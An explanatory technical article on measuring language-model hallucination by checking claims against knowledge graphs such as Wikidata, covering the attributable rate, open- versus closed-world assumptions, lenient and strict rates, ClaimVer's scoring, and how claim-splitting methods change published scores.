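# Measuring hallucination by checking model claims against a knowledge graph: how the attributable rate works and where it misleads

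## What the attributable rate is and how it is computed

The attributable rate is the share of a language model's factual statements that are supported by a knowledge graph, which is a store of facts. To compute it, an evaluator breaks the model's answers into single statements, looks each one up in the graph, and divides the number supported by the total. Researchers often report the remaining share as the model's hallucination rate, where hallucination means fluent output that is wrong or has no basis in the material the model was supposed to use. A program can do all of this without a human expert and can show the fact behind each verdict, so the method is attractive when models produce more text than people can read. Its weakness is that no knowledge graph holds every fact, so a statement may lack support because it is false or because nobody has entered the fact.

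A knowledge graph stores facts as a network in which entities such as people, places or drugs are nodes and named relations link them. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, occupation, physicist). The best-known free example is Wikidata, which is edited by volunteers and hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's data service, puts its size at more than 120 million items. Wikidata's triples use machine-readable identifiers because names can be ambiguous. For example, two items are labelled "Elvis Presley", one for the singer and one for one of his albums. Specialist graphs can be much smaller. *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (Mumtaz, Noor and Ahmed, 2026) describes a graph for cardiovascular medicine with 257 assertions.

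A claim is one checkable statement from a model's answer. It is attributable if triples in the graph fully support it, contradicted if triples conflict with it, and undetermined if no triples do either. Contradicted and undetermined claims both count as unsupported.

### False statements and unsupported statements

A true statement can be unsupported, because support depends on the source used to check it. For example, Marie Curie was a chemist, but a graph that lists physicist as her only occupation does not support that statement.

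The word hallucination has come to cover both failings. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers in summarisation then applied it to anything the source document did not support, correct or not, and it later came to mean factual error in general. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which conflict with world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt or from material the system retrieved.

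Researchers also disagree about statements that a checker can neither confirm nor refute. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) defines a statement without qualifying language as a hallucination if a human expert judges it incoherent, incorrect or merely unverified. Liu and colleagues count only claims that are false according to a stated reference, such as a document or a database, and would mark claims that the reference neither confirms nor refutes as unknown. In one of their examples, a model asserts that the capital of Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, is Freedstadt and that two million people live there. The retrieved article states that Freedonia has no real capital, so the first claim is false. The article gives no information about the population, so the second claim is unknown.

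*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 instances that a verifier had flagged, of which only 284 (47%) were true hallucinations. Most of the rest, 235, were the verifier's own errors, which are a separate problem from an incomplete source. The other 87 were discrepancies between sources or between versions.

### From attribution to a percentage

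Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, defined the test behind the word "attributable", which they called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement s is attributable to a passage P from some source if an ordinary reader would agree to the sentence "According to P, s". For example, if a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music*, a reader would accept that, according to the passage, he was 25 when the album came out, even though the passage doesn't give his age. The source could be a set of web pages or a knowledge graph. They did not judge whether statements are true, and they treated the quality of the source as a separate question. Their annotators gave one verdict per output, so a single unsupported detail was enough to fail a whole answer.

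*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) replaced that verdict with a fraction. It splits a text into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and computes the share that a chosen source supports. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, calls the two stages atomic fact generation and atomic fact validation. The calculation assumes that whether the source supports a fact is never debatable, that every fact counts equally and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet those conditions reasonably well, which is why Min and colleagues used them. Human annotators checked what three systems of the time wrote about 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. These scores measure support in Wikipedia, and the paper states explicitly that it does not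 treat truth as a single global standard.

Moving the check from text to a graph took two further changes. Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *RefChecker*, wrote claims as triples because they considered a triple's boundaries clearer than a short sentence's, but they still compared the triples with reference text. Dammu, Naidu and colleagues (2024), in *ClaimVer*, made Wikidata the reference. They adapted three verdict labels from *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023): attributable, contradictory and extrapolatory, their word for undetermined. They argue that a graph combines facts from many documents, so the evidence for a claim need not be in one passage. They also assume that the graph is up to date and has adequate coverage, but concede that this may not always hold.

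Recent work reports the same kind of measure under several names. *GraphLoom* (2026), a system that combines images, text and graph evidence, defines an "H-Rate" as the fraction of atomic claims that neither the retrieved part of the graph nor the input evidence supports. Mumtaz and colleagues report an "unsupported claim rate". In their example, a model recommends lisinopril for high blood pressure and makes four causal claims about it. One of them, that the drug also lowers LDL cholesterol, matches no triple in the retrieved part of the graph, so the rate is 0.25. They describe the claim as fabricated. That may well be right for this drug, but the rate would be the same if the effect were true and missing from the 257 assertions.

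### The two rates and the steps behind them

With A for the attributable rate, the definitions are:

A = attributable claims ÷ all claims scored

Unsupported rate = 1 − A = (undetermined claims + contradicted claims) ÷ all claims scored

To get from a model's answer to these numbers, an evaluator, or more often a program, has to:

1. Split the answer into claims, putting names in place of pronouns so that each claim can stand alone.
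2. Extract a subject, a relation and an object from each claim.
3. Link each name to a node in the graph (entity linking), deciding for instance which "Elvis Presley" the answer means.
4. Look up the triples that bear on the claim, whether a single link or a short chain of them.
5. Label the claim by comparing it with those triples.
6. Average the labels into a rate.

Real systems merge or reorder these steps. The extractor Hu and colleagues use splits and extracts in one step. ClaimVer begins with entity linking and searches Wikidata for paths of at most three links between the entities it has found. It then passes the text and the triples to a language model, which splits the text into claims and labels them together because a separate query for every claim would cost too much. An error at any step can leave a true claim without support even when the graph contains the fact.

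The last step can be done by pooling all the claims or by averaging the scores of individual answers. Suppose one answer contains ten claims, four of them attributable, and another contains two claims, both attributable. Pooling the claims gives 6/12, or 0.50. Averaging the two answers' scores gives (0.40 + 1.00)/2, or 0.70, because the short answer counts as much as the long one. Both FActScore and RefChecker average over answers. FActScore also leaves out prompts that the model declines to answer, and Min and colleagues warn that a model can score higher by abstaining often or by writing fewer facts.

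### A worked example

In this invented example, a model gives the following answer about a fictional person: "Lena Hart was born in Bergen in 1961. She worked as a chemist, led the Nordvik laboratory from 1998 to 2006 and won the Halden Medal." Everything in the answer is true, and the graph holds only three triples about her.

| Claim | Triple that bears on it | Attributable? |
|---|---|---|
| Lena Hart was born in Bergen | (Lena Hart, place of birth, Bergen) | Yes |
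| Lena Hart was born in 1961 | None | No |
| Lena Hart worked as a chemist | (Lena Hart, occupation, chemist) | Yes |
| Lena Hart led the Nordvik laboratory from 1998 to 2006 | (Lena Hart, employer, Nordvik laboratory) | No |
| Lena Hart won the Halden Medal | None | No |

Only the claim about the laboratory requires judgement. The employer triple shows that Hart worked there, but not that she ran the laboratory or when she did so, and a claim must be fully supported to be attributable. Splitting the sentence into claims differently would have changed the count. Two of the five claims are therefore attributable, so A is 0.40 and the unsupported rate is 60%. The answer contains no errors, so it would be wrong to publish that 60% as a hallucination rate.

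If the answer instead gave Hart's birth year as 1975 and replaced the medal with a prize she never won, it would contain two falsehoods. A would still be 0.40, the same as for the accurate answer, because the graph has no triple about her birth year or her awards.

Real answers have the same problem. One of the texts that Dammu and colleagues ran through ClaimVer describes Crater Lake as the main feature of Crater Lake National Park, famous for its deep blue colour and clear water. The search found a Wikidata triple that places the lake in the park but nothing about its colour or clarity, so half of an ordinary sentence was left unsupported.

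### Closed and open worlds

To read the 60% as a rate of falsehood, an evaluator has to assume that whatever the graph lacks is false. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) describes this as the closed-world assumption, under which a triple that is not in the knowledge base K does not hold in the real world. Applied to Lena Hart, the assumption implies that she was not born in 1961, did not lead the laboratory and did not win the medal, only because the graph lacks those three facts.

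Under the open-world assumption, a claim missing from the graph may be true or false. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how people build such graphs, gives the example of a graph that lists 500 of Bob Dylan's songs and 1,000 artists who have covered him. The right answer to "Has Bob Dylan written the anthem of Vanuatu?" would still be "maybe", unless the graph names another composer. Under this assumption, Hart's answer contains two supported claims and three that may be true or false. If the triples are correct and no step has gone wrong, between 0 and 60% of its claims are false, and the graph cannot narrow that range. An evaluator who wants only demonstrated errors can count just the contradicted claims, which would give Hart's answer a score of 0%. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) reports a "strict" rate of this kind alongside its ordinary one.

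The open-world reading is much safer for large general-purpose graphs, because they can lack even basic facts. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) cites a finding that Freebase, a large collaborative graph of the period, lacked a place of birth for 71% of the people in it. Undetermined claims can also be common. In the training data for ClaimVer, 3,546 of 5,342 claims, about two thirds, are labelled as having insufficient information.

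Evaluators can still easily fall into closed-world reasoning, even when they check claims against text. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and classed seven as "page-level contradictions", often because Wikipedia lacked something it should have mentioned if true. Examples were the claims that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934), which neither her page nor the film's mentioned, and that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity. Such an omission is decent evidence against the film credit, which two pages had reason to list, but weak evidence against the donation.

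The closed-world assumption can be reasonable for some relations and not for others. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) gives the example that someone whom a graph does not list as president of any country is most likely not a president. The same paper describes a compromise, the partial completeness assumption: if a graph holds at least one value for a given subject and relation, it is assumed to hold all of them. The graph has a birthplace for Lena Hart, so a claim that she was born in Oslo would count as false. It has no birth year, no award and no record of who led the laboratory, so those three claims remain undecided. The rule works badly where a relation can take several values. If Hart had also been a teacher, that true claim would count as false because the graph already lists her as a chemist.

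## Deciding what a missing fact should count as

How evaluators should count a missing fact depends on what they use the attributable rate for, even though the calculation is always the same. When they are checking whether a model kept to a supplied graph, as instructed, a claim without a matching triple is a fault. When they are estimating how often a model makes false statements from memory, an unmatched claim may be true or false. When they are measuring how much of a subject the graph contains, using claims they already know are true, an unmatched claim means there is a gap in the graph or an error in the pipeline.

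### Keeping to a supplied graph

Some applications require a model to use only an approved source. In those applications, a claim that goes beyond the source is a failure even if it is true, so absence from the graph is a valid sign of failure.

The cardiovascular framework that Mumtaz and colleagues published in August 2026 measures this kind of failure. They count a claim as unsupported if it matches nothing in the part of the graph retrieved for the case at hand. To test the framework, they asked GPT-5.4 to recommend a treatment in each of 80 patient scenarios. The model saw each scenario four times: with no graph, with facts about what each drug is for and its side effects, with the causal pathway from drug to outcome, and with both. Its unsupported claim rate was 25.9% with the drug facts, 19.2% with the causal pathway and 11.4% with both. They report no rate for the model without a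 graph, which is reasonable because it had no retrieved facts to stay within.

A low unsupported rate meant the model kept to its source, but it did not go with better recommendations. The model without a graph chose an acceptable treatment in 94.8% of scenarios, compared with 80.8% to 88.6% when it had one. Part of that gap comes from scenarios with deliberately incomplete evidence, where the model with a graph correctly recognised that the evidence was insufficient but scored zero for its choice of treatment.

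Even for this use, the evaluator has to compare the claims with the material the model actually received. The drug facts in the test did not include the causal pathway, which is in the full graph. A model that saw only those facts and correctly explained how lisinopril lowers blood pressure would be going beyond its material. The definition Mumtaz and colleagues give would count that explanation as unsupported, but elsewhere they describe the full graph as the reference for all four conditions. If the scoring followed the definition, some of the fall from 25.9% to 11.4% may have occurred because the reference covered more of the mechanism, not because the model added fewer claims of its own.

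### Detecting false statements

A model that answers from memory isn't limited to what a particular graph contains, so a claim's absence from the source is evidence that it is false only to the extent that the source would have included it if it were true. The same applies to Julia Faye's film credit and Kang Ji-hwan's donation.

Contradiction is better evidence, though it can also depend on an assumption about completeness. The prompt that Dammu and colleagues used to label ClaimVer's data includes an example in which the claim that Isaac Newton discovered radium is labeled "contradictory" because of the triple (Marie Curie, discovered, radium). The label is right, but it relies on the partial completeness assumption, since the triple does not rule out a second discoverer. The same reasoning would wrongly reject the claim that Pierre Curie, who was radium's co-discoverer, discovered it.

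An evaluator can make a missing match more informative by controlling the questions. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) generated short factual questions from Wikipedia pages, such as who played the flute on "Living in the Material World". A language model judged each answer correct, incorrect or unverifiable, and the study counted incorrect and unverifiable answers as hallucinations because every question should have an answer. This rule is sound for such questions, because the evaluator has the correct answer and any response that doesn't match it has failed the task. GPT-4o attempted about 96% of the questions, and 45% of its attempts counted as hallucinations.

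In another test, they ask models about things that do not exist, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica", a name they made by mixing real ones. Any specific information a model gives about the animal must be invented, so the closed-world assumption holds by design.

The benchmark's long answers are harder to judge because a question about, for example, the effects of a cyclone has no single correct answer. Bang and colleagues split each response into claims and compute the share that Wikipedia passages support. GPT-4o scored 71%, but the unsupported 29% may include true details that Wikipedia omits. Counting unsupported claims against a model also fits poorly with their own definition of hallucination, which is output inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. They write that content supported by any part of the training data is not a hallucination. Wikipedia is only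 one part of that data, so a claim that the model learned from a news report could count against it.

### Measuring the graph with true text

An evaluator can test the graph itself by scoring text that is known to be true. Because that text has no errors, any claim marked unsupported indicates a problem with the graph or the pipeline.

The ClaimVer data come close to such a test. Dammu and colleagues started from WikiQA, a question-answering collection whose answers are sentences from Wikipedia. They discarded the questions and kept answers that mention at least two Wikidata entities. GPT-4 then labelled the claims against triples retrieved from Wikidata, and the researchers checked the results by hand to remove poor samples. The test set has these labels:

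| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | 316 | 18.8% |
| Undetermined | 1,068 | 63.7% |
| Contradicted | 293 | 17.5% |
| Total | 1,677 | 100% |

It would be surprising if Wikidata contradicted more than a sixth of the claims in ordinary Wikipedia sentences. Dammu and colleagues do not say whether they rewrote any answers to make them false, although they mention that earlier researchers did so to create contradictory examples. Their own examples suggest that they did the same, because they include sentences an encyclopaedia would be unlikely to print, such as "Southwest Airlines has never operated any Boeing 737 models" and a claim that Pope Benedict XVI never appointed anyone significant within the Catholic Church.

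Without the contradicted claims, the attributable rate is 316 out of 1,384, or 22.8%. The training set gives almost the same figure, 22.0%. If the 1,384 remaining claims are true, about 77% of them would count as hallucinations under a closed-world reading.

But removing the contradicted claims may not remove all the altered text. The sentence about Benedict XVI also claims that he never taught the importance of understanding God's redemptive love, which ClaimVer labels undetermined. Other false claims may be among the 1,068 undetermined claims. If altered sentences produced as many undetermined claims as contradicted ones, removing another 293 claims would raise the attributable rate to 316 out of 1,091, or 29.0%, and most of the text would still lack support.

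These figures are good evidence that mostly true prose can have a very low attributable rate. A model that scored 25% under the same procedure would have done about as well as Wikipedia. But the figures do not measure how much of Wikipedia's content is in Wikidata. The labels depend on which triples ClaimVer's search retrieved, so a fact in Wikidata may still count as missing. GPT-4 also made labelling mistakes, some of which Dammu and colleagues acknowledge remained after their checks. The same baseline would not apply to model answers on other subjects, or to text that mentions fewer entities.

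### ClaimVer's graded score

An evaluator can also give undetermined claims partial credit. ClaimVer assigns each claim a number:

| Result for the claim | Claim score |
|---|---|
| Attributable | 2 |
| Undetermined, with at least one relevant triple | 1 |
| Undetermined, with no relevant triple | 0 |
| Contradicted | −1 |

The scale gives credit when related information is present, even if it does not show whether the claim is true. An invented detail about a well-documented person can therefore score higher than a true statement about an obscure person, which gets no points.

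ClaimVer multiplies each claim score by a match score, which measures how closely the triples resemble the claim. Half of the match score is the similarity in meaning between the two, and the other half is the share of the claim's entities that also appear in the triples. The results are combined into a KG Attribution Score (KAS) between 0 and 1:

x = sum over all claims of (match score × claim score)

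KAS = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γx)), with γ = 1 if x is zero or more, and γ = 3 if x is negative

The larger γ is meant to make errors lower the score more than correct claims raise it. It applies only when the total is negative, so an answer with enough attributable claims gets no extra penalty.

Because the formula adds claims up, it favours long answers. Suppose every match score is 0.8. An answer with one attributable and one contradicted claim has x = 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8 and a KAS of 0.69. An answer with ten of each has x = 8 and a KAS above 0.999. The attributable rate is 0.50 for both answers.

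The sum also applies no penalty for missing facts, because a claim with no relevant triple adds zero. An answer with one attributable claim and nine such undetermined claims scores 0.83, the same as the attributable claim alone. An answer made up entirely of undetermined claims scores 0.50.

However, the scores that Dammu and colleagues print fit an average over the claims rather than the sum in this formula. The Crater Lake text has one attributable claim with a match score of 0.942 and one undetermined claim with a match score of zero. The formula's sum is 1.884, which would give a KAS of 0.87. Averaged over the two claims, that sum becomes 0.942, which gives a KAS of 0.72, and the printed score is 0.719. Their other examples with more than one claim also fit an average, to within 0.01.

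The difference changes how much a missing fact affects the score. With averaging, the answer with one attributable and nine undetermined claims falls from 0.83 to 0.54, because the undetermined claims dilute the supported one. Averaging also removes the advantage of length, so the two half-contradicted answers would both score 0.60. Anyone who compares KAS values needs to know which version produced them.

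### Lenient and strict rates

Most evaluators report simpler rates, and their results depend heavily on how they count undetermined claims. RefChecker labels claims as entailment, neutral or contradiction, which correspond to attributable, undetermined and contradicted.

Hu and colleagues define hallucinations as claims that the reference does not support, which would include neutral ones, but they report the share of each label separately. For anyone who wants a single number, they suggest scoring entailed claims 1, neutral claims 0 and contradictions −1. An answer with five entailed and five neutral claims then averages 0.5, and so does one with six entailed claims, three neutral ones and a contradiction, even though only the second conflicts with the reference.

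Expert labels in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) show how much the choice matters. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to a language model. A legal expert compared 838 claims from generated answers with the relevant legal text. Each answer concerned either the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, or Luxembourg's civil code. The rates in the last two rows are calculated from the expert's counts.

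| | GDPR | Civil code |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 295 | 284 |
| Neutral | 151 | 77 |
| Contradicted | 7 | 24 |
| Lenient rate (neutral and contradicted) | 34.9% | 26.2% |
| Strict rate (contradicted only) | 1.5% | 6.2% |

The GDPR answers look worse than the civil code answers under the lenient rate but better under the strict one. The claims and the expert's judgements are the same in both cases, so the reversal comes entirely from how each rate counts neutral claims.

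A companion study by the same researchers, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, reports both rates for eight systems, each of which pairs one of two search methods with one of four language models. It gives the share of claims that are hallucinated and the share of answers that contain at least one such claim. On the GDPR questions, GPT-5 with the E5 search method hallucinated in 36.2% of its answers under the lenient rule, the second-worst result, and in 5.3% under the strict rule, the best result. Its share of hallucinated claims fell from 5.6% to 1.5%.

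These lenient and strict figures are not fully comparable, though. The strict rate counts only contradicted claims, while the lenient rate also counts neutral ones, so the strict rate should never exceed the lenient one. Yet on the civil code, the strict rate per claim is higher for five of the eight systems. For example, GPT-5 with the keyword search method BM25 has a lenient rate of 1.2% and a strict rate of 6.1%.

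The benchmark paper suggests a likely explanation. Its "hallucination" figures match the companion study's lenient rates, and Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli define them as the share of claims that neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports. A claim that contradicts the reference answer but is supported by a retrieved passage could therefore count as a hallucination under the strict rule but not under the lenient one. If this happened, some of the change in GPT-5's rank comes from checking claims against different sources, as well as from changing the rule.

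Strict rates also depend on how well a program can recognise contradictions. When Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli ran RefChecker on the expert's GDPR claims, it marked nearly 40 as contradicted but found only one of the seven real contradictions, a precision of 2.6%. A strict rate based on its labels would be over 8%, compared with 1.5% from the expert's labels. RefChecker did better on the civil code, where it found eight of 24 contradictions with a precision of 24.2%. When real contradictions are this rare, even a small number of false alarms can make up most of the contradictions a program reports, so a strict rate can still overstate hallucination.

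### The case for counting undetermined claims as failures

A more basic weakness of a strict rate is that inventions rarely contradict anything in the graph. A graph mostly records what is true, and it seldom has a triple that rules out a made-up prize, meeting or side effect. Lena Hart's false award, for example, was undetermined, not contradicted. A model that constantly invented obscure details could have a strict rate near zero. Counting undetermined claims as failures would catch those inventions and require support for every claim, as a doctor or a judge would probably want.

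In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had three language models write reports on the contents of two Android phones. They instructed the models to use only the supplied evidence, cite it and avoid unsupported interpretation. The researchers split the six reports into 612 claims and set aside 17 that made no factual statement. Of the other 595, the evidence supported 424 and contradicted four. Another 163 were unsupported, and the remaining four were overstated or incomplete.

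The study's hallucination rate of 28.1% includes both unsupported and contradicted claims. Counting only contradictions would reduce it to 0.7%, which would be badly misleading because an investigator cannot report a guess merely because no evidence refutes it. For example, a timestamp on a phone does not establish who was holding it. The researchers had decided in advance that the evidence from the second phone justified no reportable findings, but the models still produced 38 unsupported claims and one contradicted claim about it.

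But this case depends on the instructions. They required the models to stay within the evidence, and the researchers checked the models' claims against that same evidence, so an unsupported claim broke a rule whether or not it was true. When a model answers a general question from memory and an evaluator later checks the answer against Wikidata, no such rule applies. Calling the undetermined claims hallucinations would then mistake a rule about which evidence is allowed for a finding about whether the claims are true.

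Applying the burden-of-proof argument outside such settings also penalises true claims about people, places and drugs that the graph covers poorly, so a model could improve its score by leaving those claims out. A user who wants a safe answer from an approved source may accept losing those claims. Someone comparing the factual knowledge of two models should not, because the model with more knowledge of obscure subjects could receive the lower score.

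Undetermined claims include fabrications, so an evaluator who ignores them will miss many of the errors that matter. But they also include most of the claims in the Wikipedia sentences used for ClaimVer. The label doesn't show what proportion are fabricated, so an evaluator has to check a sample of undetermined claims against something other than the graph.

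## Splitting an answer into claims

Every rate described so far divides one count of claims by another, but a model's answer isn't already split into claims. The evaluator has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. That decision changes both the number of attributable claims and the total, so the same answer can get very different scores when checked against the same graph.

### Sentences, clauses, atomic claims and triples

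Sentences are the easiest units to find, but a sentence often contains several facts, and if one is missing from the graph, the whole sentence is unsupported. Clauses are smaller but can still combine facts, such as a place and a year of birth. Evaluators therefore often use triples or atomic claims, such as FActScore's atomic facts.

*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) gives four requirements for an atomic claim. The claim should be too small to divide further without losing meaning, complete enough to match what the answer said, checkable, and understandable without the surrounding text. Annotators split 500 Chinese answers by these rules and got 4,956 claims, about ten per answer and two per factual sentence.

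Small claims can leave out context needed to check them. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. RefChecker splits this into three triples, one of which states only that France has a population of 64.5 million. A checker could reject that triple after comparing it with a figure for another year or one that includes the overseas departments. VeriScore (2024) keeps the statement as one claim, so a wrong year would make the whole claim fail even if the population figure were right.

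TriQua, the system that Liu and his co-authors built, keeps the basic triple and attaches the year and the exclusion to it as qualifiers, which it scores separately. Wikidata also attaches qualifiers to its triples, so this format should suit a graph, although the researchers tested it only against text. They ran all three splitters on 200 long GPT-4 answers and had a language model judge the resulting claims:

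| Splitter | Unit | Claims | Faithful to the answer | Able to stand alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Triple | 5,198 | 92.9% | 91.3% |
| VeriScore | Sentence with its context | 10,686 | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| TriQua | Triple with qualifiers | 10,032 | 98.5% | 95.4% |

A second judge model ranked the splitters in the same order on both measures. VeriScore extracted about twice as many claims as RefChecker from the same answers. TriQua's total would be 15,216 if its qualifiers were counted separately.

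### Making claims checkable

A program that looks up claims one at a time can't check "She worked as a chemist", so the splitter has to replace "she" with "Lena Hart". The same problem can arise without pronouns. One sentence in the ClaimVer data begins "Based in Blagnac, France, a suburb of Toulouse" and names Airbus only at the end. ClaimVer copies claims from the text without rewording them, so its first claim from this sentence has no subject. Dammu and colleagues acknowledge that this claim makes sense only when read with the last claim from the sentence.

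Language models usually handle this well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer, and 13 (3.2%) needed surrounding text to make sense. But a splitter that supplies context can add too much. Liu and colleagues found that VeriScore sometimes added details missing from the original text, which may be why its claims scored best on standing alone but not on faithfulness.

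Splitting an answer into claims can drop small details that change what a claim means. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) instruct the splitter in *MedRAGChecker*, a system for checking medical answers, to keep negations, uncertainty and conditions inside the triple. "Drug A is not recommended for condition B" becomes (Drug A, is not recommended for, condition B). Without the "not", a checker would test the opposite of what the model wrote. Similarly, a side effect that a drug "may cause" keeps the word "may".

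The evaluator also has to leave out statements that nobody could check. Of the 2,907 sentences that Zhang and colleagues classified, 2,484 were factual, 258 were opinions, 64 were instructions and the remaining 101 were mostly sentences such as rhetorical questions. They split only the factual sentences into claims. If the answer about Lena Hart ended by calling her the finest chemist of her generation, counting that opinion as a sixth claim would lower A from 2/5 to 2/6, though the model would be no less accurate. The evaluator has to keep any statement that someone could check, even if this particular graph doesn't cover it. Dropping the Halden Medal claim because the graph has no awards would raise the score by hiding a gap in the graph.

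### Rescoring the Lena Hart answer

The answer about Lena Hart scored 0.40 when divided into five claims. Here is the same answer divided in four ways, with the same three triples in the graph:

| Division | Attributable claims | All claims | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Clauses | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Five claims | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Eight claims | 3 | 8 | 0.375 |

Neither sentence is fully supported, because the first includes her birth year and the second includes the medal. Splitting by clause isolates her occupation, which the graph supports, but keeps her birthplace and birth year together. In the eight-claim version, the graph supports three claims, which are her birthplace, her occupation and her work at the laboratory. The five unsupported claims are her birth year, her leadership of the laboratory, the year she started leading it, the year she stopped, and the medal.

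The score rises and then falls because a finer split adds claims to the total as well as to the attributable count. Suppose S of an answer's N claims are attributable, and the evaluator splits one unsupported claim into k parts, of which j are attributable. The rate then changes:

from S ÷ N to (S + j) ÷ (N + k − 1)

The rate rises if j ÷ (k − 1) is greater than the old rate and falls if it is smaller. Separating Hart's birthplace from her birth year gives j = 1 and k = 2, so the ratio is 1 and the rate rises from 0.25. Splitting the laboratory claim into four parts gives j = 1 and k = 4, so the ratio is 1/3 and the rate falls from 0.40. Splitting a claim that the graph already fully supports can never lower the rate, because all of its parts are also supported.

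The eight-claim version also has some overlap. Anyone who led the laboratory presumably worked there, so the claim about working there adds little. An evaluator could defend keeping it or leaving it out, but leaving it out lowers the rate by almost nine percentage points, to 2/7, or 0.29.

The rate of actual errors also depends on how the answer is split. If the answer wrongly gave Hart's birth year as 1975 and was otherwise correct, half of its sentences would be false, but only one in five or one in eight of its claims would be. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the evaluator counted.

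### How much published scores depend on the splitter

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured this effect on FActScore. They took the biographies that 12 language models had written of 500 people for the original FActScore study, and changed only the method of splitting them. One method, PredPatt, extracted claims from the grammatical structure of each sentence, and a language model then rewrote them as ordinary English. The others prompted a language model to do the splitting. The same checker compared all the claims with Wikipedia. These are the averages across the 12 models:

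| Splitting method | Claims per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt from the WiCE dataset | 20.2 | 33.0% |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 33.8% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% |
| Prompt to split as much as possible | 32.9 | 34.9% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 24.1% |
| FActScore's prompt with fewer examples | 33.9 | 35.3% |
| Prompt based on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism | 43.5 | 33.0% |

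The coarsest and finest methods gave the same score, even though the finest produced more than twice as many claims. PredPatt's score was much lower because it often produced claims that weren't in the original text. For example, it turned a mention of "civil rights" into "Rights are civil". The source sentence supported only 86% of PredPatt's claims, compared with 94% to 98% for the other methods.

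The splitting method could also change the ranking of models. GPT-4 came first with every method except PredPatt, which put it third behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B. PredPatt may just be a bad splitter, but a much smaller change, using fewer examples in FActScore's prompt, also reversed the order of two models. Vicuna 7B scored higher than Vicuna 13B with the original prompt (35.2% to 34.1%) and lower with fewer examples (34.9% to 35.7%).

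All of these models are now old, and Wanner and colleagues tested only English biographies. But the arithmetic behind the result doesn't depend on how good the models are, and the TriQua comparison shows that newer splitters still produce different numbers of claims from the same text.

### Measuring the quality of a split

To compare splitters, Wanner and colleagues counted the claims per biography that were supported by the original sentence. This rewards splitters that divide a text finely without inventing anything. Their Russell-inspired prompt scored highest, with 42.3 supported claims per biography. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) objects that a splitter could score well by paraphrasing the same claim repeatedly. It proposes three measures instead: completeness (how well the claims together cover the original), correctness (the share of claims that the original supports), and semantic entropy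 (which falls when claims repeat each other).

To calculate semantic entropy, a program groups claims when one implies another and then applies this formula:

semantic entropy = −sum over all groups of (P × log P)

P is the share of claims in the group. Four unrelated claims have an entropy of 1.39, using natural logarithms. If two of the four are paraphrases of each other, the entropy falls to 1.04.

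Entropy isn't useful by itself, because a splitter can score highly by inventing a variety of unrelated claims. In Huang's tests, the small model Llama-3.2-3B had by far the highest entropy, 2.62, but a correctness of only 11%. Qwen3-32B had an entropy of 0.32 and a correctness of 95%. Correctness also matters because a splitter can correct a model's mistake. If an answer gives the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty and the splitter outputs the right one, the model gets credit for a fact it got wrong.

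Comparing a splitter's output with a reference split is harder, because people can reasonably split the same text in different ways. The best model that Dammu and colleagues trained for ClaimVer, Solar-10.7B, reproduced the exact text of 1,031 of the 1,677 reference claims, or 61%. Its labelling accuracy of 89% covers only those 1,031 claims. If every mismatch counted as a failure, only about 920 claims, or 55%, would have both the right text and the right label, but this is too harsh because many of the mismatched claims may have been reasonable. The Airbus claim, for instance, could be one claim about where the company is based or several about where Blagnac is. Still, the 89% excludes the claims that the model split differently from the reference, and those may well be harder to label.

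### Whether finer splitting makes checking more accurate

Finer splits show more precisely where an error is, but they don't always lead to better verdicts. Huang tested seven fact-checking programs on whole claims and on the same claims split into parts, where a split claim passed only if all its parts did. All seven were less accurate with Huang's splitter than without splitting. With GPT-4 as the splitter, three improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. Liu and colleagues found similar results in 2026 with a much stronger checker, Qwen3.5-397B. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 86.2% when it judged short claims whole. Splitting them with TriQua gave 85.9%, with VeriScore 83.6% and with RefChecker 81.1%.

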